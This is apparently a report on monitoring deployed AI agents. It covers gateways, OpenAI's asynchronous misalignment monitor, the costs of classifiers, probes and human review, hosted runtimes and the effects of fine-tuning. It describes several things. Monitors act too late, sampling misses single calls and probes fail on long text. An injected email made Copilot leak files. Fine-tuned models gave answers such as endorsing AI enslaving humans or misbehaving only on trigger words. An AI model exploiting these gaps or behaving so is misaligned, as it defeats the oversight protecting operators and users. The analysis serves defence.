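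Gusto has put a gateway between its agents and the tools they reach through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The gateway inspects prompts and limits what the agents can do with each tool, and it applies those limits before auto mode makes a decision. Anthropic gives no figures for what the gateway catches, so the example shows that a company can run one but not how much protection it adds.

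Gateways are well suited to enforcing fixed rules. If a company keeps its bank login only on the gateway, every agent has to go through the gateway to pay anyone, regardless of who developed the agent or which mode its user has chosen. The gateway can then block any transfer to an account not on the supplier list.

The gateway is less suited to judging what the user wanted. A request to delete a customer's record looks the same whether the user asked for the deletion or the agent misunderstood the task. A command that deletes files on an employee's laptop may never pass through the gateway. If a cloud company ran a gateway between the scaffold and the model, it could read the prompts and the proposed tool calls, but the customer would have to let that company inspect them.

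### GPT-6 Astra on the developer's servers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a misalignment monitor that runs on OpenAI's own servers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the monitor covers every run in which an external customer's agent uses tools. OpenAI says the system requires significant computing power and is similar to the one it uses internally. The monitor reviews the conversation and the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is going beyond the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes that nobody requested.

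OpenAI runs this monitor *asynchronously*, so the agent keeps working without waiting for approval. The monitor can pause or end the conversation if it detects a potentially severe problem, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur first. If the invoice agent sent €18,400 to a thief, the money could be gone before the monitor intervened, though the monitor might still prevent the remaining payments if the agent had forty invoices to pay.

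The next step depends on how the customer connects to the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that users of ChatGPT and Codex may be able to review the action and continue. In the API, which companies use to build their own agents, the task stops and the customer cannot resume the conversation.

Some API customers receive only alerts. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers, the system can stop a conversation only if it can recognise a new request as a continuation, for instance because the customer uses stored reasoning or a continuous connection. Otherwise it checks the requests and can alert a server that the customer has set up, but it does not stop the agent, so the customer has to collect the alerts and act on them. The older Chat Completions interface has no misalignment monitoring. The claim that monitoring covers all tool use still appears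 to hold, because OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* specifies that Astra can call tools only through the newer interface.

Stopping an agent also requires cooperation from the operator's scaffold. OpenAI can refuse to produce the model's next step, but it cannot stop a command the scaffold is already running. OpenAI tells developers to stop sending further actions, avoid automatic retries and check what the agent has changed. An alert that marks a request as paused confirms only that OpenAI registered the block.

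The external monitor differs most from OpenAI's internal one in who responds to an alarm. Inside the company, the monitor pages staff who can stop the work, but in outside deployments, the user or the customer's security team has to decide whether the alarm was justified. OpenAI expects some legitimate work to trigger alarms. In a simulation on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, its monitor gave 34 of Astra's responses one of the two highest severity ratings, or about 630 per million tasks. OpenAI cautions that the rate could be quite different for customers, whose tasks differ from these. OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

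Customers with zero data retention are still monitored but learn less about what the monitoring finds. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells them that the company cannot explain in detail what the system detected and that they cannot resume the chat. Alerts to their security teams may also lack a reason, so staff have to reconstruct events from their own records. A bank that chose zero retention to protect its clients could lose hours of an agent's work to a false alarm that a customer without zero retention could have dismissed.

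OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's existing safety checks for zero-data-retention customers judge each interaction separately. OpenAI is testing a system that would look for patterns across related interactions while showing its staff only the type and severity of a risk.

OpenAI could also make its servers hold actions before they reach the customer. Astra's separate safeguards against misuse already pause the output when patterns inside the model suggest that it is about to produce harmful content, while another check examines it. The misalignment monitor probably runs alongside the agent because waiting at each of hundreds of steps would slow the agent down. OpenAI advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. The operator therefore has to hold a payment or a deletion in the scaffold or the gateway, and may not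 have set up a check in either.

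## Working out what monitoring costs at scale

Operators sometimes leave out a check because it costs too much. Monitoring adds expense or delay in four ways. The monitor is usually a model, so it uses computing power every time it reads what an agent has done. An agent that has to wait for a verdict finishes its work later. Resampling uses more computing power because the untrusted model has to write the same step again. If people read the flags, someone has to pay them.

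### Computing for the monitor

Anthropic has published the most detailed cost figures, for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version added 23% to the cost of *inference* (running the trained model) and refused 0.38% of customers' traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) say in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the added cost and the refusals limited where the company could use the system.

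Their replacement works in two stages, as auto mode's classifier does. A cheap first check reads every exchange but cannot refuse one by itself. Its false alarms use some computing but don't annoy customers, so the engineers can set it to flag exchanges on slight suspicion. If the first check costs *a* per exchange, the second costs *b*, and the first passes a share *p* of exchanges to the second, the average cost per exchange is *a* + *pb*.

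In an intermediate version, the first check was a small model that cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times the cost of running the second check on everything. The first check accounted for more than three quarters of this. Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the small model with a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses numbers Claude already computes as it writes, so it costs almost nothing to run. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which reduced the average from 0.43 to roughly 0.055, about an eighth as much.

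The finished system uses 3.5% as much computing as the older design. If the older design added 23% to inference costs, the new one adds about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The percentage would probably be higher for a smaller model, because the second check would cost the same while the model it protects would cost less to run.

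The new system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of the drop from 0.38% probably did not come from the two-stage design. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073%.

Google DeepMind found similar savings when it screened prompts to its Gemini models for requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a comparably capable model check every interaction could double the cost of the service. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. One combination, in which a probe decided the clear cases and only the uncertain ones went to Flash, made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost.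 The error bars are wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

### Why an agent's actions cost more to judge

These classifiers look for dangerous content, which is a narrower task than judging what an agent does. Instructions for making a chemical weapon are dangerous whoever asked for them, but a command that deletes jobs on a cluster is dangerous only in some contexts, so the monitor has to read the context as well. An operator should therefore budget more than 0.8% for monitoring an agent.

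Agents' records are also long, and cheap probes can fail on long text. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of mostly computer code that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One standard design missed 99% of the harmful requests. Another wrongly flagged 13.6% of the harmless prompts, and in a two-stage system each false alarm could go to the expensive model. Training directly on long prompts cost 22 times as much. The team's redesigned probes avoided that cost and cut false alarms on long prompts to between 1% and 2%, but they still missed many attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

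Checking before every action adds a lot of reading. If a session has 200 checked actions and each adds 500 tokens to the record, the full record is 100,000 tokens long, but a monitor that started from the beginning at every check would read about 10 million. A server can avoid most of this work by storing the results of earlier processing, and Anthropic sends the auto mode classifier only part of the record along with the pending action. Even so, the cost depends on both how much the agent writes and how often the monitor checks.

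OpenAI's figures suggest how much more compute the broader task takes. In August 2026 the company expanded its monitoring to cover training and evaluation runs with tools as well as all use of GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes OpenAI's estimate that this takes "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". OpenAI gives no figure for monitoring external customers' tool use, saying only that it comes "with significant compute cost". A spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site, that the 20% cost reflects internal research, so the figure for customers could differ. But OpenAI says the external system parallels the internal one, which makes 20% a more sensible starting guess than 0.8%.

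| Monitoring | Extra computing for every $100 spent running the model | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 version | $23 | Dangerous content |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | About $0.80 | Dangerous content |
| OpenAI's expanded monitoring | About $20 | Misbehaviour by agents |
| A comparably capable second model that reads everything | Perhaps $100 | Whatever its instructions specify |

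Who runs the monitor also affects the price. A probe reads the model's internal activations, which an operator can't access when it rents the model through an API. The operator has to pay for a separate model to do even the first check, unless the developer runs the check or the operator hosts an open-weight model itself.

### Delay

A monitor that holds actions for review makes the agent wait for a round trip to a server. In Claude Code, this delay occurs mostly with shell commands and network operations.

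The two-stage design reduces waiting in the same way it reduces computing. Suppose, to use invented timings, that the first check takes half a second and the second takes five seconds. If 8.5% of calls go to the second check, the average wait is 0.5 + 0.085 × 5, or about 0.9 seconds, and a session with 200 checked calls spends about three minutes waiting. The same monitor may therefore suit an agent that works overnight, where three minutes hardly matters, but not a customer service agent that talks on the phone, where a pause of a second at each step could ruin the conversation.

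Checking several actions together is one way to reduce waiting. In Claude Code's Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes many tool calls. The classifier reads the program once, before it runs, and does not check the calls inside it. This avoids a wait for each call, but the classifier has to approve later calls before the earlier ones have returned results.

Anthropic can now also check actions on its servers as part of the request that produces them, so the check doesn't need a separate classifier request. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action, and after ten such responses in a row it can stop the agent's turn. Operators should therefore count a monitor's outages as part of the delay it causes. Letting actions through during an outage would delay customers less, but it would also turn off the protocol for all of them at once.

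Asynchronous monitoring, which OpenAI uses for Astra, avoids nearly all of this waiting by giving up the chance to stop the first harmful action.

### Resampling

If the scaffold redraws a share *f* of the agent's steps *k* times each, the cost of generating those steps rises by a factor of 1 + *fk*.

Auto mode's first check flags 8.5% of harmless calls, and 0.4% are still flagged after the second. If each flagged call is redrawn three times, resampling after the first check would add 255 drafts per 1,000 harmless calls, raising generation costs by 25.5%. Resampling only after both checks would add 12 drafts, raising costs by 1.2%.

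The more expensive option catches more dangerous actions, because the second check lets through some that the first one caught. An operator might pay the extra 25.5% for payments and deletions, where a miss could do serious harm, and use the cheaper option for other actions.

The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes that every redraw costs as much as the original step, although the server has already processed the preceding conversation. It also assumes that the scaffold always redraws *k* times, when it could stop at the first acceptable draft. But resampling also raises the cost of monitoring, because the monitor has to check every new draft. Anthropic says that a false alarm in auto mode leads to a single retry. At that rate, false alarms would add about 0.4% to the cost of generating the checked calls.

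### People to read the flags

Human audit is much harder to make cheap. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's customers make 100 million checked tool calls a day and that a person reviews every flag. A false-positive rate of 0.4% produces 400,000 flags a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 33,000 hours, a full day's work for about 4,200 people. Because agents also run at weekends, the developer needs about 5,800 reviewers working five days a week. At $30 an hour, the reviews cost $1 million a day, or one cent for every checked call.

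Nearly all of that money would be spent on false alarms. If one call in 100,000 is dangerous, customers' agents attempt 1,000 dangerous calls a day, and a monitor that misses 17% of them catches 830. About one flag in 480 would then be real, so a reviewer would spend, on average, a working week on false alarms for each dangerous call they found.

Nobody knows what share of calls is dangerous, and the share of flags that are real depends heavily on it. About 17% of flags would be real if one call in 1,000 were dangerous, but only 0.02% if one in a million were. Whatever the share, the developer would need thousands of reviewers, because the 400,000 false alarms would occur even on a day when no agent did anything dangerous.

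The most direct way to need fewer reviewers is to reduce false alarms. If the developer could match the 0.05% flag rate of the new Constitutional Classifiers, it would need about 520 reviewers, but that rate comes from the narrower task. The developer could also spend more on computing for the monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's internal monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking at its maximum reasoning effort (Ellis, 2026, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*). The roughly 1,000 alerts it produced in five months would take one person about two weeks to read at five minutes each. The comparison shows how an expensive monitor can save on wages, although reading the record of an entire task may well take longer than five minutes, and OpenAI counted tasks instead of single calls.

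If the developer instead sends refusals back to the agent, as auto mode does, it needs another way to learn about the 830 real cases.

### Sampling and tiering by risk

Companies faced a similar problem in network security when they began to put more of their operations online. Srikumar and Nguyen describe two of the solutions. Companies sampled their traffic, for example by logging one data packet in every 1,000, and they used *tiering*, which means concentrating monitoring on the places where an intrusion would do the most damage.

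A developer can sample flags in the same way. Reviewing a random 1% of the flags in the example would take 42 people instead of 4,200. They would see about eight of the 830 real cases on an average day and about 250 over a month, enough to estimate to within about 12% how often the monitor catches real danger. A developer can use sampling to tell whether a new model behaves worse than the last one, but 99% of the real cases would go unread.

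The developer also learns very little from it about misses. The 170 dangerous calls that the monitor lets through each day are among more than 99 million unflagged ones. A random sample of 4,000 unflagged calls would have less than a 1% chance of including any of the 170.

Having the monitor read only a sample of calls is riskier still. If it checks one call in 1,000, the computing bill falls by 99.9%, but on average it checks only one of the day's 1,000 dangerous calls and cannot block the others. Packet sampling works for network traffic because a large transfer consists of many packets, and a sample will probably include some of them. But an agent can delete a database with a single tool call, which a sample would probably miss.

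Tiering works better if someone can tell in advance which kinds of calls are most likely to be dangerous. Suppose that the riskiest 5% of calls, such as payments, deletions and changes to permissions, contain 80% of the dangerous ones, and that the monitor's error rates are the same for this group as for other calls. The table compares the results if reviewers read every flag from this group, a random sample of all flags, or every flag.

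| Flags that people read | Flags a day | Reviewers | Real cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 401,000 | About 4,200 | 830 |
| A random 1% | About 4,000 | 42 | 8 |
| A random 5% | About 20,000 | 210 | 42 |
| All from the riskiest 5% of calls | About 20,700 | 215 | 664 |

Tiering costs about the same in wages as reviewing a random 5%, and it finds sixteen times as many real cases. It gives up the 166 flagged cases in the lower tier, which no person reads. The gain depends on the assumption that 5% of calls contain 80% of the danger. The monitor may also raise more false alarms among risky calls, because harmless deletions are harder to tell apart from harmful calls than harmless searches are.

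Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that enterprises start tiering their monitoring without waiting for common industry standards. They criticise companies for choosing what to monitor based on engineering budgets, which they compare to a hospital choosing which patients to watch by the price of the sensors. In their example, an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications deserves more monitoring than one that summarises meeting notes. They also recommend that companies log less by leaving out some reasoning steps and tool calls. This lowers storage costs, but a step that investigators later need may be missing.

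However, an agent's job description can be a poor guide to its risk tier. Srikumar and Nguyen mention a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker's email make it send out a user's sensitive files. A company that thought of Copilot as a tool for summarising documents might have put it in the lowest tier. It would be safer to tier agents by what they can access, so that a note-taker that can read confidential files and send email counts as high-risk. An operator that does this will probably find fewer low-risk agents than it hoped, and save less on monitoring.

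A sensible arrangement would automatically check every action that could do serious damage, have people review flags from the highest tier, and sample the rest. The sample would show whether the lower tier was still as safe as the operator assumed.

### Who pays

Until 7 August 2026, subscribers paid for the extra tokens that auto mode's classifier used. Anthropic then stopped charging for these tokens on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and said it planned to do the same for Enterprise, API and cloud customers. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, dates that second change to 19 September, when the classifier began to run on the server by default.

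Some of these customers can still be charged for checks. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code makes its own classifier requests if the server does not review a session, and these requests count towards usage on Enterprise plans, the API and the cloud platforms. The server may not review a session because the platform or region doesn't yet have server-side checks, or because the operator's own gateway removes the request for a review or the results. A company that installed a gateway to make its agents safer may therefore pay for a check it could have had free, although Claude Code does display a notice about the charges.

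Making the checks free removes one reason a customer might turn monitoring off, but Anthropic still has to absorb the computing cost or recover it through its prices. That gives the company a stronger reason to make the classifier efficient, but also a reason to accept a cheaper one that misses more, and customers would have trouble noticing the difference. The temptation is small if the overhead is about 0.8%, but at 20% a developer that monitors thoroughly could be at a real disadvantage against a competitor that doesn't.

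Customers may be willing to pay for monitoring if it replaces something more expensive. In the illustrative example, approving all 100 million daily calls by hand, at five seconds each, would take users about 139,000 hours a day. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). The people who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive, so auto mode may not explain the whole difference. But even a much smaller gain could cover the cost of a classifier that adds one or two per cent to the computing bill.

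Anthropic's decision covers only the classifier. Operators still pay for log storage, any gateway they run, the time their agents spend waiting and their own reviewers. At the bank whose agents check new clients, reviewers with the necessary expertise will cost more than the $30 an hour in the example. The bank could save a lot of money by having them read only the cases in which an agent turned a client away, but then nobody would review the clients that agents wrongly accepted.

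## Running customers' agents on the developer's own servers

An operator can rent a *hosted runtime*, in which the developer or a cloud company runs the scaffold as well as the model, so the operator does not have to build the scaffold, store its logs or guard its passwords. Anthropic offers one called Claude Managed Agents, and OpenAI launched its Agents API in September 2026. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Bedrock AgentCore, which also runs agents that use other companies' models.

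When monitoring happens at the model service, the customer's scaffold may keep running after the monitor has stopped the conversation. A hosted runtime removes this weakness because the company that runs the monitor also runs the software that would carry out the next step.

### What the runtime adds

Suppose the company with the invoice agent moves it to a hosted runtime. The scaffold that receives the agent's request to transfer €18,400 now runs on the developer's servers, where it can hold the request while a monitor checks it. An employee can't skip that check by editing a settings file on a laptop.

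The runtime can also keep passwords away from the agent. OpenAI stores a customer's secrets in a *vault* and gives the agent's sandbox only a placeholder. When a request leaves for a host that the customer has approved, a proxy swaps the placeholder for the real secret. If planted text persuades the agent to print the secret, the agent prints only the placeholder. Managed Agents works in a similar way, and *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, a review by the outside engineer hi120ki, concludes that the design eliminates token theft through prompt injection. A hijacked agent can still misuse its access, because the proxy checks which host a request is going to, and a fraudulent payment can go to the same bank as a legitimate one.

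Records are also easier to collect. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the service stores each session's history, and the customer can fetch all of it. An investigator at the bank that checks new clients would find much of the information in one place, where otherwise it would be scattered among several companies.

Pausing is less disruptive because the service also stores the state of the sandbox, so a session can resume where it stopped. A false alarm then delays the customer's task, whereas a customer of OpenAI's ordinary API can lose the whole task. Since the developer runs every session's scaffold, it could presumably pause all the sessions if it found a model misbehaving, without first contacting thousands of operators.

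Operators need to know which of their controls do not affect sessions already running. Deleting a secret from OpenAI's vault does not stop a session that is already using it, and the secret remains valid at the bank, so the company has to cancel the session and ask the bank to revoke the login. Anthropic's *Permission policies* explains that changes to an agent's tool permissions apply only to sessions that start afterwards, so an operator that tightens a rule during an incident should end the sessions under way.

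### Whose users and whose work

A developer that hosts the runtime therefore has much of the control it has in a laboratory, although the users, data and tasks are not its own. It runs the scaffold, holds the logs and can stop the agent. If the agent works in the developer's sandbox, the developer also controls the machine.

Under Anthropic's optional "auto" policy, the server judges each tool call, then runs it, denies it or asks the customer. It considers the user messages sent by the customer's application but ignores any apparent permission in web pages or tool results. Many applications pass on messages from the public, and Anthropic warns that the server will treat a stranger's message as the customer's own intent, which can lead it to allow a call. The server refuses some calls no matter who asks. For the rest, Anthropic advises customers to require approval for any tool they would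 not let a stranger use without review.

Anthropic can find out who typed a request in its own offices. When it hosts a customer's agent, it knows which customer's application sent the message, but the customer has to keep track of who the user is. The developer also can't tell, just by hosting the scaffold, whether a supplier's new bank account is genuine or whether an invoice is in dispute.

### Three services compared

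| | Claude Managed Agents | OpenAI's Agents API | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the scaffold | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS runs either the customer's own agent code or a ready-made scaffold |
| Where commands run | Anthropic's sandbox or the customer's | OpenAI's sandbox, a partner's or the customer's, which can be a laptop | A separate virtual machine for each session, or managed machines in the customer's AWS account |
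| Who holds the records | Anthropic, until the customer deletes them | OpenAI, until the customer deletes them, plus abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Amazon's CloudWatch service, if the customer enables traces and logs |
| Models | Claude | OpenAI's | Any developer's |
| Checks before an action, by default | None for built-in tools; customer approval for outside services connected through MCP | On the customer's own machines, automatic review only if the customer enables it | Whatever the customer's agent code contains; AWS recommends a gateway |

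The last row is the most surprising, because Anthropic and OpenAI run the scaffold and could require a monitor to approve every risky action, but they leave this to the customer. By default, Anthropic lets the agent's built-in tools, including shell commands, run without confirmation, and no toolset uses the auto policy unless the customer selects it. This default is looser than the one in Claude Code, where auto mode is on for most individual and team plans.

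The loose default is defensible because a command in Anthropic's sandbox can damage only what is in the sandbox or reachable from it, and outside services connected through MCP require approval. The containment is weaker if the customer has put confidential files in the sandbox and left the network open. OpenAI allows outbound connections from its hosted sandbox by default, although customers can block them or limit them to a list of up to 100 hosts. A customer that uploads its payroll file and accepts every default could give an agent access to that file, a shell and the whole internet.

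When a customer chooses the auto policy, Anthropic enforces it more strictly than it can in Claude Code. The customer's software cannot override a denial, and the API rejects any attempt to approve the call afterwards. The record shows the outcome and a reason code, and an auditor could count both without reading the conversations. Under the default policy, the record shows only that the call was allowed.

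Some protection does not depend on these settings. GPT-6 Astra's misalignment monitor should apply in the Agents API too, though it may act too late to stop the first payment. AWS's *Security and access controls* says that every session of its ready-made scaffold runs in its own small virtual machine. That separates customers from one another but doesn't check whether a transfer is sensible. The agent acts under an access role that the customer owns, so if the customer gives that role too many permissions, the agent has them too. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* lists tight permissions and a gateway as recommendations.

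AgentCore is also the service most likely to leave an investigator with no evidence. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* explains that the machine shuts down after a session and AWS erases the session's data from its memory. This is good for privacy, but an operator that forgot to enable traces and logs may have little to examine after an accident. CloudOptimo's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a vendor's guide, says that these are available only "when enabled".

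### Tools and machines outside the runtime

All three services let customers keep part of the work on their own machines. In Anthropic's version, the customer runs a *worker*, a program that collects tool calls from Anthropic, carries them out locally and returns the results. The Decoder wrote that companies could move tool execution into their own infrastructure, but Anthropic was not handing over full control of the agent.

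Anthropic can still refuse to send a call to the worker, but its *Security model* says that it does not inspect the customer's sandbox and cannot detect tampering with the software in it. Anthropic's log shows which command it sent and what the worker reported back, but the report may be false if someone has altered the worker. The customer also decides what the sandbox can reach over the network, and if the customer sets no limits, a hijacked tool can contact any address.

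Customers can also write tools that run in their own applications. Anthropic's permission policies do not apply to these tools, yet the most consequential actions may well happen through them. For example, OpenAI's vault cannot supply a secret for signing a request, so OpenAI tells customers to keep such secrets in their applications and let the agent call a function there. If the invoice company's bank requires signed payment orders, the step that needs checking happens outside the developer's runtime. The developer can still see that the agent called the function, but only the company's own code can compare the account number with its list of suppliers and refuse the payment.

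Other agents run outside the runtime. A coding agent may run its scaffold on an employee's laptop, and OpenAI says that the agents in Frontier, its enterprise product, can work in local environments and companies' own clouds as well as on OpenAI's servers. If an operator moves only some of its agents into the runtime, the runtime's records will not cover everything its agents do.

### Data that may not leave

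The stored history that makes a hosted runtime useful for control also excludes some customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's hosted runtimes have similar retention terms, although Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) described the two companies as diverging over retention. Neither runtime offers zero data retention, even if the customer supplies the sandbox, and both keep a session until the customer deletes it. OpenAI offers data residency for the Agents API only in the United States. Anthropic's contract for handling patient data under HIPAA does not currently cover Managed Agents, so an American hospital could not use the service on patients' records.

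A customer's own sandbox keeps only some of the customer's data from Anthropic. The Decoder reported Anthropic's claim that files never leave the customer's environment. That may be true of the files themselves, but Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* says that tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic, because the model needs them to decide what to do next. If the agent opens a client's credit history, Anthropic receives the text the agent reads.

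Anthropic also lets customers run the whole Managed Agents service on their own infrastructure, and that version can qualify for zero data retention. The customer then presumably controls the scaffold and the records again, so the developer loses most of what the hosted runtime added. AWS has moved partly in this direction. InfoQ (2026) reported that AgentCore can now run agents on managed machines in the customer's own account for up to 14 days, compared with eight hours before. Several agents can share one of these machines and its files, which makes joint work easier but gives a misbehaving agent access to more.

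### One runtime for everybody

On a shared runtime, a safeguard can fail for every operator at once. Suppose 1,000 operators each run their own monitor, and each monitor fails one day a year. On an average day, about three operators are unprotected. If they all rely on one monitor that fails equally often, all 1,000 are unprotected on the same day and protected for the rest of the year. The average number of unprotected operators is the same, but the shared failure is much worse if an attacker can wait for it or if the same faulty model is running everywhere.

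The shared monitor would probably fail less often than monitors run by individual customers, because the developer has specialists to maintain it, while a small firm may not notice for weeks that its own monitor has stopped. But if the runtime refuses actions while the shared monitor is down, as Claude Code does, every customer's agents stop at the same time. That is probably right for payments, but a company that relies on agents to answer urgent calls needs another way to answer them.

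The ability to pause every customer's agents also gives the developer power over its customers. It could pause them because a model is dangerous, because a classifier is wrong or because of a commercial dispute, and it would hold much of the evidence about the actual reason. Customers can reduce this problem by regularly copying the session history to their own storage. Sometimes two companies share the power to pause agents. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced a runtime for OpenAI's models on Amazon's infrastructure. In an arrangement like that, the contract should specify who reads the alarms and who can stop a session.

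### Leaving the runtime

Customers have commercial reasons to stay. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* argues that a scaffold needs tuning to a particular model's behaviour, and that with Managed Agents the developer does this work as the model changes. OpenAI charges Agents API customers only for the tokens and tools their agents use. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) quotes a customer, Ciridae, whose evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 after it switched. OpenAI chose that testimonial for a product launch, so it is weak evidence of what other customers would gain. Still, even a modest improvement could persuade operators to accept monitoring that they would never have installed for its own sake.

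A company whose instructions, stored memories and tools are all tuned to one developer's scaffold becomes dependent on that developer, because leaving will be expensive when prices rise or the terms change. AgentCore reduces this dependence on the model's developer, since AWS says it works with any large language model, but the customer then depends on AWS.

A customer that objects to the checks can keep using the model but run its own scaffold. OpenAI has made this easier by publishing the code of the scaffold behind the Agents API. It warns that such applications do not automatically inherit its Auto-review, so their builders have to add their own reviewer. The developer still sees the model's traffic and can monitor it.

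The developer loses even this if the customer moves to an open-weight model on its own machines. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds and a developer makes a check compulsory on a new model in January, customers who need that level of ability can get something similar without the check by about May. The gap may be wider for long, difficult tasks, and a company that leaves has to find the hardware and staff to run the model. But software for this exists. AgentScope, for example, documents a managed-agent service that customers deploy themselves, with its own vault for passwords.

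Most companies will probably not go to that trouble to escape a classifier that rarely interrupts them. Companies planning something the developer would block have a much stronger reason to leave. Suppose that 2% of customers leave and that they accounted for half of all dangerous actions. The developer would record half as many dangerous actions as before, but the total would be unchanged because the other half would continue where the developer could not see them. A regulator that relied only on the developer's figures would think compulsory monitoring had worked very well.

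Hospitals and banks may also leave because the runtime's terms exclude their data, but developers could win many of them back with a version that meets their rules. The cloud company could still check customers who leave to avoid monitoring, because many open-weight models will run on rented machines. AWS could require a monitor for every agent on AgentCore, whatever model it uses, but customers could then rent plain servers instead, and AWS couldn't monitor companies that use their own hardware.

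## Keeping the protocol valid when customers fine-tune and reconfigure

Customers who keep the developer's monitor still change the agents it monitors. Suppose the company with the invoice agent tests its protocol in March by planting forged invoices, and the monitor catches 95% of the fraudulent transfers. In April the company *fine-tunes* the model, training it further on the company's old emails to suppliers. In May it lets the agent edit the list of supplier accounts, and in June it switches to the developer's next model. By July nobody knows whether the monitor would still catch 95%, or how much damage the transfers it misses would do.

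The expected monthly loss is roughly *N* × *p* × *m* × *D*, where *N* is the number of actions, *p* is the share that are dangerous, *m* is the monitor's miss rate and *D* is the average damage from a dangerous action it misses. The March test measured only *m*. Fine-tuning can change *p* by changing how the model behaves, and it can change *m* by removing the signs of danger the monitor relies on. The new permission raises *D*, since an agent that can edit the list can pay anyone. If *p* and *m* both double and *D* rises tenfold, the expected loss with the same monitor is forty times what it was in March.

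### Narrow training with broad effects

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported that narrow training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Even training on old emails might therefore make a model dangerous. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed that result and added new experiments.

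They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. As expected, the fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. For instance, it claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later model, gave them about 50% of the time.

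Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had explicitly asked for it, say for a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up the intent the examples imply. Other researchers have produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, at rates of up to 40%. A company that fine-tunes a model on old emails that routinely misled suppliers about payment dates might produce the same effect without realising it, though nobody has tested that case.

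In these results, misaligned answers were more common when the questions resembled the training data. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed fine on the plain questions. Fine-tuning can also produce a model that misbehaves only when a particular word appears in the prompt. A developer that retested every customer's fine-tune with the same chat questionnaire could therefore pass a model that misbehaves when it fills in that customer's payment forms.

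Inspecting the training data cannot replace a retest. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment in which a GPT-4.1 model, misaligned by training on insecure code, generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned. Anyone who inspected this data would have found only lists of numbers, though few customers will train on the output of a misaligned model.

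A developer that sells fine-tuning may be able to reduce the risk during training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports that general misalignment is more stable than narrow misalignment and fits the training data better. A model can still learn only the narrow behaviour if training penalises it for departing from the original model. Betley and colleagues cite a follow-up in which general misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code.

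This research doesn't supply a value for *p*. Most of the training sets were at least partly synthetic, GPT-4o graded the answers, and Betley and colleagues concede that their questions may not predict whether a model would cause harm in practice. A model that recommends a hitman in a chat will not necessarily divert a payment. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models by now, but the effect was stronger in the more capable models, so their age is no reason to expect newer models to be safer. The evidence is still strong enough to justify retesting after every fine-tune, even if the customer hasn't changed the model enough to count as its provider under European law.

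### Probes that stop matching the model

Fine-tuning also affects the low-compute probes that developers use as a first check, because it changes the model activations that a probe takes as input while the probe's own weights stay fixed.

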